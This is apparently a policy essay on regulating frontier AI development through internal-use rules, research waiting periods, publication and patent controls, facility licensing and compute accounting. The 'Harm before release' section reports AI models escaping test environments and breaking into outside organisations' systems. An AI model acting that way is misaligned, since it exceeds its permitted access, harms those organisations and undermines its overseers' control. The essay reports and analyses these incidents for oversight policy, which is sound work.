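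Research is the most valuable internal use because its benefits carry over to the next model. A developer could use an unapproved model to write training code, design experiments and produce training data, then submit only the successor for approval. The successor might pass every test, and an agency that examined only that model would not learn how much the unapproved one had contributed. The agency could ask for a history of every model that contributed, as the FDA asks for original records, but it would have to catch developers who left something out.

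Two things limit a developer's ability to avoid approval by using a model only internally. The first is that some developers need the revenue from releases. Anthropic, for example, cannot keep paying for its computing unless it sells something or persuades investors that it soon will. A developer that needs approval for its next product has reason to keep the agency's trust, as drug companies do. A law could also let the agency refuse a release because the developer had broken the rules on internal use. This would work less well on Google or Meta, which could fund themselves from their large advertising businesses in the meantime.

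The other limit is competition, because a company that holds back its best model to speed up research gives its rivals a chance to win customers. But competition also gives the company a reason to be less careful during training, so it is a weak safeguard.

### Harm before release

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino reported that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

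Approval before release might not have prevented any of this. It might even have created more opportunities for it, since an approval agency would demand more testing, and the models got out during testing. Drug law deals with the same problem by regulating human trials separately from final approval. A release rule for AI that didn't cover how tests are run would be like a drug law that required final approval but didn't control human trials.

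The incidents are weaker evidence about the larger fear that a company could permanently lose control of a model or use one to gain dangerous power. The reported break-ins were limited, and the companies found and disclosed them. Outsiders can't tell how many others the companies missed or kept quiet about. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for independent examination before both internal and external deployment.

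### Waiting periods for AI research

Amodei (2026) agrees that the law should cover what developers do internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes that developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block either step if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Amodei's most unusual proposal is a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this in small ways, such as having models write code that filters training data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor and no human understands how. He suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen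 the wait.

A waiting period would reduce what a developer can gain from a model without approval. If the model no longer gives the developer a head start in research, more of its value depends on release. A waiting period is also simpler to apply than a safety test, because officials need only a date and a list of forbidden uses, and do not have to decide whether the model is dangerous.

The rule could fail because the wording of its list is open to dispute. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably improving the next model, and perhaps a safety researcher who uses it to find out why the last one misbehaved is too. Lawyers could also argue about "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer might make ten small upgrades, none of them significant, instead of one large one. Violations would take place on the company's own computers, so outsiders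 could learn of them only from its logs or its staff.

The penalty would also have to be large. If serving customers still took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, at least $70 million a day went on research and other internal work. A new model that made this work 15% more productive would be worth about $10 million a day, roughly the maximum penalty that the FRONTIER Act would set for one violation of an emergency order. This crude comparison leaves out the value of beating a rival. The threat of prosecution may matter more than fines, which a company can pay for its executives, because they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

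Anthropic has begun a small trial of the idea. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results as medians:

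| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the group's model, the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Such a short delay makes sense if research continues during the pause, because the developer can apply what it learns to the run when it starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself, and does so again with every new model.

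The estimates depend on a contested model of how AI will speed up AI research, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also assume, generously, that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, so a law with the loopholes above would probably have a smaller effect. The ranking of the measures seems more believable than the exact numbers.

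Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but considers them far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Domestically, Amodei would block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without adequate safeguards, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap avoids arguments about whether a particular model is safe, and inspectors could check it more easily than they could check what each engineer asked a model to do. They would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and counting chips would not be enough to do that.

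Anthropic's measures bind no other developer, and Anthropic can drop them at any time. They can help people drafting a law see whether a waiting period is workable and how much it burdens a developer, but they provide little evidence of whether a developer less interested in the idea would obey one.

### The case for regulating release alone

There is a reasonable case for regulating AI models only at release. A model used only inside a company has a few thousand users, all employees who can be disciplined and have colleagues watching them, while a released model may have hundreds of millions, some of whom want to do harm. Officials can also test a finished model, but halfway through a training run nobody knows quite what it will be able to do. Rules on training would burden many experiments that come to nothing, and even the FDA leaves exploratory laboratory work alone.

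The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support part of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology changes the world when people put it to use, which usually happens much more slowly than invention. If they are right, an impressive model in a laboratory is not an emergency, and governments have time to regulate uses as they appear.

Ordinary law also applies to models used only inside a company. A company whose model breaks into someone's computers can be sued, and it has its own systems to protect. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doubts that it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of Amodei's plan but agrees with him on this point, because a developer stands to keep most of the profit from moving fast, while a large enough disaster would cost other people far more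 than the company could pay them.

The argument for requiring approval before release is convincing for ordinary misuse, such as fraud or harmful advice, which requires many users or at least some malicious ones. It is much less convincing for AI research, where the developer is the main user and can deploy a new model across the whole company in a day, so the slow spread of technology through the economy offers little protection.

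The comparison with the FDA also supports control before the point of release. The agency ignores a molecule in a dish because it can hardly hurt anyone, but it steps in before the first human dose, usually years before any sale. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to that first dose is probably when the developer connects it to the internet, gives it free access to the company's code or uses it to help develop its successor. A rule that applied from that point would exempt most small training experiments but cover a company that never intended to sell the model.

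## Publication and patents as points of control

A journal or patent office can turn away people who broke the rules, but this matters only to those who want to publish or get a patent. Similarly, the threat to block a release doesn't constrain a company that only uses its model internally. A government can forbid publication altogether, which slows the spread of a discovery, but the researcher can usually carry on with the work.

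### Journals and the registration of drug trials

For decades, a drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones that made its drug look good. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding studies in which an antidepressant had failed to help children. Three months later the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which includes the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

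Researchers responded quickly. According to the ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*, the largest register held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect and over 40,000 by April 2007. Ganguli's *A Question of Quality* reports that registrations from universities surged the most before the deadline, which makes sense because academics need publications for their careers.

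Companies registered trials too, since a paper in a leading journal helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. They added 2,670 studies between May and October 2005, a little over a quarter of the total increase. But *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that 24% of these records left blank the "primary outcome", the main result that a trial is designed to measure. A company that doesn't name it in advance can wait for the data and then emphasise whichever result looks best.

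The journals were also lax about enforcing the rule. Mathieu and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2009 that, of 323 trials published the year before, fewer than half had an adequate registration and more than a quarter had none that they could find. Editors have a reason to be lenient, because they lose a good paper if they reject it over a missing registration. The policy clearly made thousands of trials visible, but there is less evidence that it changed how people ran them. The journals' policy was also not the only cause of the later growth in registration, because Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials in 2007.

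### Patents on the use of human embryos

A 1998 European Union directive bars patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, held a patent on nerve-cell precursors made from human embryonic stem cells, and Greenpeace challenged it. In October 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an invention cannot be patented if it requires destroying a human embryo, even if someone else did so long before. The court noted that the directive governs patents and does not regulate research.

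Much of the work evidently continued in Europe, although some scientists had predicted that it would leave. The EU went on funding embryonic stem cell research. In 2015, surgeons in London treated the first patient in a Pfizer-supported trial of eye cells grown from embryonic stem cells. These examples don't rule out a slowdown, because nobody can count the projects that companies decided not to start.

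Companies could also get around the ruling by patenting the same invention in the United States or keeping their methods secret. European drug law would also stop competitors from relying on their trial data for several years. In 2012 a German court let Brüstle keep a narrower patent, limited to cells obtained without destroying embryos.

Refusing a patent reduces the inventor's profit, but it is a poor way to stop an experiment that many other people want to run. It can even help the technique spread, because competitors may then use it without paying.

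### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the United States can also forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence or other agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office withholds the patent while the order lasts. In peacetime the government must renew each order every year, but it can do so indefinitely.

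The mildest secrecy orders prohibit only export, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* stresses that the government can impose an order on an invention that a company or individual owns and developed without public support. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison.

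Most orders cover inventions with some connection to the government. The Patent Office calls those on private inventors "John Doe" orders, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
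| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders over these five years, or about 11%. They accounted for none of the sharp rise in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, gives the best available count for fiscal 2025. It puts the total at 6,543 and new orders on private inventors at 18.

Private inventors get little warning that their work may fall under a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent version the public can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

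The system's main weakness is that the government learns of a private invention only when someone applies for a patent. An inventor who expects a secrecy order can keep the invention as a trade secret instead of applying. Nestor adds that since 2013 patent law has been more forgiving of inventors who publish before they file, particularly abroad. By the time the government issues an order, foreign engineers may already have read about the invention.

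Secrecy orders can still slow other people's research. The economist Daniel Gross studied the thousands of orders issued during the Second World War and found that they helped keep technology out of public view, but reduced the number of later inventions that built on it. The original inventor, who already knows how the invention works, can continue to improve it.

### The attempt to restrain cryptography

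US officials tried several tools, including secrecy orders, to control academic research on cryptography, the study of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had few serious competitors outside governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared that such research would lead other countries to find and replace their weak codes, or help them break American ones.

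The agency had already tried to control funding, telling the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1975 that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this claim, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The NSF agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review grant proposals, but would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA code, and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. The NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need to be classified and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

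Export law was more intimidating, because it carried criminal penalties and applied even to researchers without a grant. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming symposium might break the rules on exporting arms. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student the university might not pay for his defence. His faculty adviser presented the paper for him. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas on cryptography.

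The secrecy orders did not last long either. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, and three engineers in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted them by October.

Officials and academics then tried cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

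Accounts differ on how well the review worked. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and raised concerns about only two, which it settled with the authors. Pierce claims that researchers largely ignored the scheme. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 suggests real participation, but researchers who objected could stay out. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could be published despite the scheme. Wallerstein also doubted that the model would suit other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and one agency with the expertise to judge their work.

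Neither voluntary review nor the export controls on products, which lasted until 2000, stopped the spread of strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was expanding to more countries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that the 1999 survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Even so, Vermeer thinks the restrictions very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption.

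Secrecy also did not prevent independent discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s and kept them secret until 1997. American academics independently discovered the same ideas within a few years. In 1979 a US federal court barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after someone else published similar information.

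### The influenza papers

In late 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of two papers that described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Both teams had received US government funding. In January 2012 they and other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers that spring and summer. The Dutch government had also required the team at a medical centre in Rotterdam to get an export licence before sending its paper to *Science*.

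The scientists had already made the viruses by the time the board saw the papers. Leaving out the methods might have hindered someone trying to copy the work, but it could not have prevented a laboratory accident during the original experiments.

### What AI developers publish

A frontier AI developer needs a journal even less than a drug company does. Customers can try a model themselves, so the developer does not need a published paper to persuade them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, an estimate of the computation used to train it and a breakdown of its training data. OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and the model was still a commercial success.

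Other developers have also become more secretive. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed their criteria between the last two editions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But they found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute, the information a regulator of training would most want.

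The scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI, so a company can evidently disclose a lot and stay in business. But IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose by revealing its methods.

Journals and AI conferences still have some power to set standards for the papers that companies choose to submit, because many AI researchers want to publish and a company that forbids it may find it harder to hire them. However, a company is unlikely to submit a paper on its most valuable training method.

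Refusing patents would also have little effect. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but competitors have built their businesses on transformers. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because a rival would use the method in its own data centre, where the patent holder can't see it. The application must also explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, so a developer with a valuable method will often do better to keep it secret.

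A developer could avoid a secrecy order just as easily by never applying for a patent, because the application triggers the government's review. Even if the government imposed secrecy another way, the developer could still use its method to train more capable models. Secrecy would reduce the number of companies that could build a dangerous model, but it would not make the original developer more careful.

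### Open weights and the abandoned export control

The closest AI equivalent to publishing a dangerous paper is releasing a model's weights, although readers of a paper must still repeat the work. A government can identify the developer and order it to wait before release, but nobody can retrieve all the copies afterwards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly on the Internet. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them could keep their copies.

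The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained the classification. The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed it, as Morrison Foerster explains.

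This episode does not show whether the government could have enforced such a control. But the control had an obvious gap, because it exempted published weights. For many foreign countries, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to even one company, but it could have posted them online for everyone without a licence.

Even if the US banned its companies from releasing model weights, people could still download foreign models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare models available on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

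Three months may understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have not released. The figure is also an average across many tasks, so open models may be further behind on the skills that worry governments. But even if the gap is a year, keeping American weights secret would give governments only a limited time to prepare before similar capabilities become available to anyone.

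Chinese developers depend partly on methods and outputs from American models, including through distillation, so greater secrecy in the United States might widen the gap between them and American developers. But Chinese companies also do capable research of their own, which American secrecy would not stop.

### Whether secrecy helps or harms oversight

If a company does not disclose how it trained and tested a model, independent scientists can't repeat its safety tests or find flaws in its methods, which makes carelessness harder to notice. Legislators may also base rules on false assumptions. For example, lawmakers who relied on outsiders' overestimates of Anthropic's training compute would have expected a 10²⁶ threshold to cover more of its models than it did.

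The history of cryptography offers some support for openness. Hellman and his colleague Ralph Merkle published an early public-key code in 1978, and another academic broke its basic version in 1982. If a company had kept the design secret and sold it to banks, the flaw might have gone unnoticed until a thief found it. Wallerstein also argued that excessive secrecy could harm national security, because businesses needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage.

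Publishing a flaw in a code is useful mainly because people can switch to a better code. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this reasoning from computer security may not apply to AI, where some harms have no simple fix. If a paper explains how to train a model that can help design a pathogen, a software update can't protect people from that pathogen. Publishing more efficient training methods also weakens chip controls, because other developers then need fewer chips.

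The two sides are partly talking about different information. An overseer needs to know how much compute a training run used, what the safety tests found and whether anything went wrong. A competitor or terrorist would rather have the weights and the training recipe. A law could therefore require developers to report the safety information to a regulator, as the EU's AI Act partly does, while letting them keep the recipe secret.

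Information that helps regulators can also help a developer's rivals. When Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed how little compute most of the company's recent models had used, he gave regulators a good reason to reconsider their thresholds, but he also told every rival with a modest number of chips that it might be able to build a frontier model. A developer could give such figures to a regulator in confidence, but outside scientists could not then check the regulator's conclusions. The regulator would need its own experts, as the NSA had when it reviewed cryptography papers, and would have to cover a much larger field.

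## Licensing and inspecting laboratories and data centres

A developer that publishes nothing and applies for no patents still has to do its research somewhere, and a government can license the place. Under Britain's embryo law, for example, a research licence covers particular premises and names a "person responsible", who must make sure that the staff, equipment and procedures are suitable. Inspectors can enter the premises and examine the records. If the regulator suspects there are grounds for revoking a licence, it can suspend the licence immediately for up to three months, and anyone who continues the research during the suspension commits a crime.

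A possession licence mainly covers the material, whereas a premises licence makes one person responsible for everything that happens in the building. A premises licence also lets the regulator stop all work there while it investigates, without first proving which experiment broke the rules.

### Reactors, containment laboratories and embryo laboratories

Licensing and inspection work best on buildings that are conspicuous, expensive and hard to move. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses about thirty research and test reactors in the United States, most of them at universities. Companies need the same licence, including Dow Chemical, which has had a small reactor in Midland, Michigan, since 1967. After fuel overheated at a government research reactor in Maryland in February 2021, the operators could not restart it until the commission agreed in March 2023.

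Maximum-containment laboratories, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola, need airlocks, filtered air and their own waste treatment. A new federal one in Kansas cost about $1.25 billion. The United States has no general licence for such buildings, because the federal rules apply to select agents (listed dangerous pathogens and toxins) and to grants, but Boston requires its own permit. Boston University finished a laboratory there in 2008, which it could not practically move elsewhere. It could not begin work at the highest level of containment until the city's health commission approved it in December 2017, after years of lawsuits and safety reviews.

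An embryo laboratory is much easier to move than a data centre, since it needs little more than a clean room, incubators and microscopes. British regulators can keep track of embryo research mainly because the embryos come from patients at clinics that also need a licence. Someone who set up a laboratory in secret would struggle to get embryos.

| Facility | What makes it conspicuous | Rough cost | Can the owner move it? | What an inspector can recognise |
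|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Shielding, radiation and fuel deliveries | Millions of dollars or more | No | Fuel and signs of how the reactor has run |
| Maximum-containment laboratory | Special air and waste systems | Hundreds of millions of dollars | No | Samples, animals and safety equipment |
| UK embryo laboratory | Very little | Far less | Yes, within days | Embryos and their age |
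| Data centre for a frontier training run | Power supply and cooling | About $1 billion, mostly for chips | Only the chips | Chips, but not what they are computing |

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the building code in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

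Harper told the county and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials returned with an inspection warrant in March 2023, and the story became public that summer. Some vials had labels such as HIV, while many had a code or no label. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed at least 20 infectious agents from the labels but would not test the samples, so nobody knows what most of the vials held.

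The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a fugitive from Canada who used a false name. He had moved to Reedley from a similar site in Fresno after a fire and the threat of eviction. His company had bought pathogens from respected American laboratories. The House Select Committee on the CCP pointed out that Americans must show identification to buy some cold medicines, because they can be made into methamphetamine, but no such rule covered pathogens outside the select agent list. No federal agency oversaw privately funded research on those pathogens either. The committee concluded that nobody knew how many similar laboratories existed, because they were not monitored.

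Reedley is better evidence about unregistered storage than about dangerous research. The committee found that Zhu's business was relabelling cheap imported test kits as American-made. Someone may have tested at least one pathogen on the mice, but the purpose was unclear. Apart from any in the freezer labelled "Ebola", the pathogens did not look like those of a weapons programme.

The committee also strongly criticized the CDC. A CDC official told Newsweek that the report contained numerous inaccuracies and that the agency had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. If the agency did lack that authority, the legal gap was wider than the committee thought.

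If the law had required a licence, a man living under a false name would probably not have applied for one, but Harper could have asked to see it on her first visit, and its absence would have been reason enough to close the building. Suppliers could have asked for it too. Since 2015, Canada has required a federal licence for most laboratories that work with pathogens able to cause human disease, whoever pays for the work.

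In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, as the city manager complained in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The court put off his sentencing until 26 October and then postponed it again, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). State officials were due to remove the last materials on 9 November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). That was almost four years after Harper saw the hose.

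Little has changed in federal law since then. In early 2026 authorities raided a house in Las Vegas and linked the laboratory inside to the one in Reedley. According to the Congressional Record, Kevin Kiley, a California congressman, told the House that the same company and people had run both laboratories, and he called for immediate action. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research did not close the gap.

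### Finding a large data centre

A data centre that can train a frontier model is much harder to overlook than Zhu's warehouse. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, about the same as 33,000 average American homes.

OpenAI's own totals suggest that this is about right. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100. A year earlier, it had 0.6 gigawatts and the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At those rates, 29,000 chips would need between 32 and 44 megawatts.

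The leading sites are far bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, enough for 17 such runs at once.

Outsiders can already find the biggest data centres using public information. Epoch AI's tracker of frontier data centres, launched in November 2025, combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. Its analysts estimate a site's power partly from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above. But the companies had announced most of these sites, so the tracker is only weak evidence that outsiders could find a data centre whose owner wanted to hide it.

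A case in Memphis is more informative, because outsiders discovered gas turbines that xAI had not publicised. The company had converted an old factory into a data centre in about four months, using turbines for some of the power. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, photographed 35 turbines from the air, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. A thermal camera showed that 33 were giving off heat.

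A 40-megawatt site would attract less attention than a one-gigawatt site. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, so a 40-megawatt site is less than a thousandth of the total. After another year of sixfold improvement in algorithms, the same capability would take only about 7 megawatts, which a factory can use without attracting attention.

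A register of data centres would help, in addition to satellites. The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 360 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, to report their energy use to a central database. The purpose is to save energy, but an AI regulator could use the same kind of list to identify who owns the large sites, and then concentrate on buildings with a heavy power supply that were missing from the list.

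### Local votes and building permits

Local governments already decide whether companies may build data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The news organisation Capital B found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

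Some politicians want to go further and temporarily halt new data centres. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, introduced bills to do this. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium that would last until there were stronger safeguards on AI.

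A building permit is a poor way to control what a company trains. Officials issue it before construction, on grounds such as noise, water and traffic, and have no reason to check later what the computers are used for. Those grounds apply equally to a data centre for hospital records and one for frontier training. A developer that is refused a permit can often build in the next county, and its existing sites keep running.

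A data centre can also change tenants without any building work. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A licence for that building would have to specify whether the "person responsible" was xAI, the owner, or Anthropic, the user.

A widespread ban on building data centres would still hold back AI research by limiting developers' computing power, but only gradually, and it would make existing ones more valuable. It could also push developers abroad, where American inspectors have no right of entry.

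A city could in principle go beyond planning rules and license the research itself, as Cambridge did for recombinant DNA. But Cambridge could borrow technical standards from NIH, and its inspectors could look at laboratories and ask about organisms. A city licensing AI training would have no comparable standard, and its inspectors would see very little of a training run.

### What an inspector would see

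An inspector who doubts the label on a vial can have a laboratory test the contents. It is harder to see what a data centre is being used for, because the rows of cabinets look much alike and the same chips may run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon.

Power use and network traffic give some clues about whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. The load from customers depends more on the time of day. Training also needs a great deal of traffic between the chips.

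These clues were more useful when training consisted mostly of pretraining. When a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, the chips do almost the same work as when it answers a customer. Electricity readings can't show whether the developer will discard the answer, send it to someone or use it to improve the next model.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests measuring computing power from the speed of the chips, their memory and how they are connected. That works well for checking a site's capacity, but inspectors need the company's records to find out what the company used it for.

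Suspending a data centre's licence would also be a blunter penalty than suspending a laboratory's. If a regulator switched off a large data centre because of one training run, every customer who depended on it would lose service. Ordering the developer to stop only that run would be better, but the regulator would then need a way to distinguish it from the data centre's other work.

### Accounting for the work

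The most detailed plan for doing this comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to make it possible to check a promise to slow down AI research, and their method resembles a company's financial accounts. It has four steps:

1. **Log.** The developer keeps a database that accounts for all its computing, in chip-hours. Each entry for a research job names the person who started it, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. Entries for a running model record which model it was and how much text it processed.
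2. **Classify.** The developer converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Chips that are idle get their own category.
3. **Disclose.** Every two weeks, say, the developer publishes the share of computing in each category, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
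4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, and another 2% for producing customer answers that it later trains on. They count that 2% as helping capabilities too, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. Under an agreement to slow down, that total might fall to 20%, while the share for serving customers might rise to 51%.

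The second step is the hardest. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely, and the company doing the sorting has an interest in the result. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests reducing this problem by requiring developers to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for work that also benefited its rivals. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code in safety experiments for fear of revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

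A developer could also disguise research as customer service by having an outside firm use its model to produce training data, recording the job as service to a customer, and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from others or train on their customers' data. It hopes that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections would deter most cheating, with auditors inside the companies as a further check.

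A company could evade the basic version of Dean and Larsen's method. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. This estimate is for a proposed system and would be more convincing after a trial in which one team tried to hide work from another.

Even if the estimate is right, and it means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s could misreport about 100,000 of them, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that had to limit capabilities research to 20% of its compute might be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. The method could therefore enforce a large reduction in the overall pace of research, but it could not rule out individual forbidden training runs.

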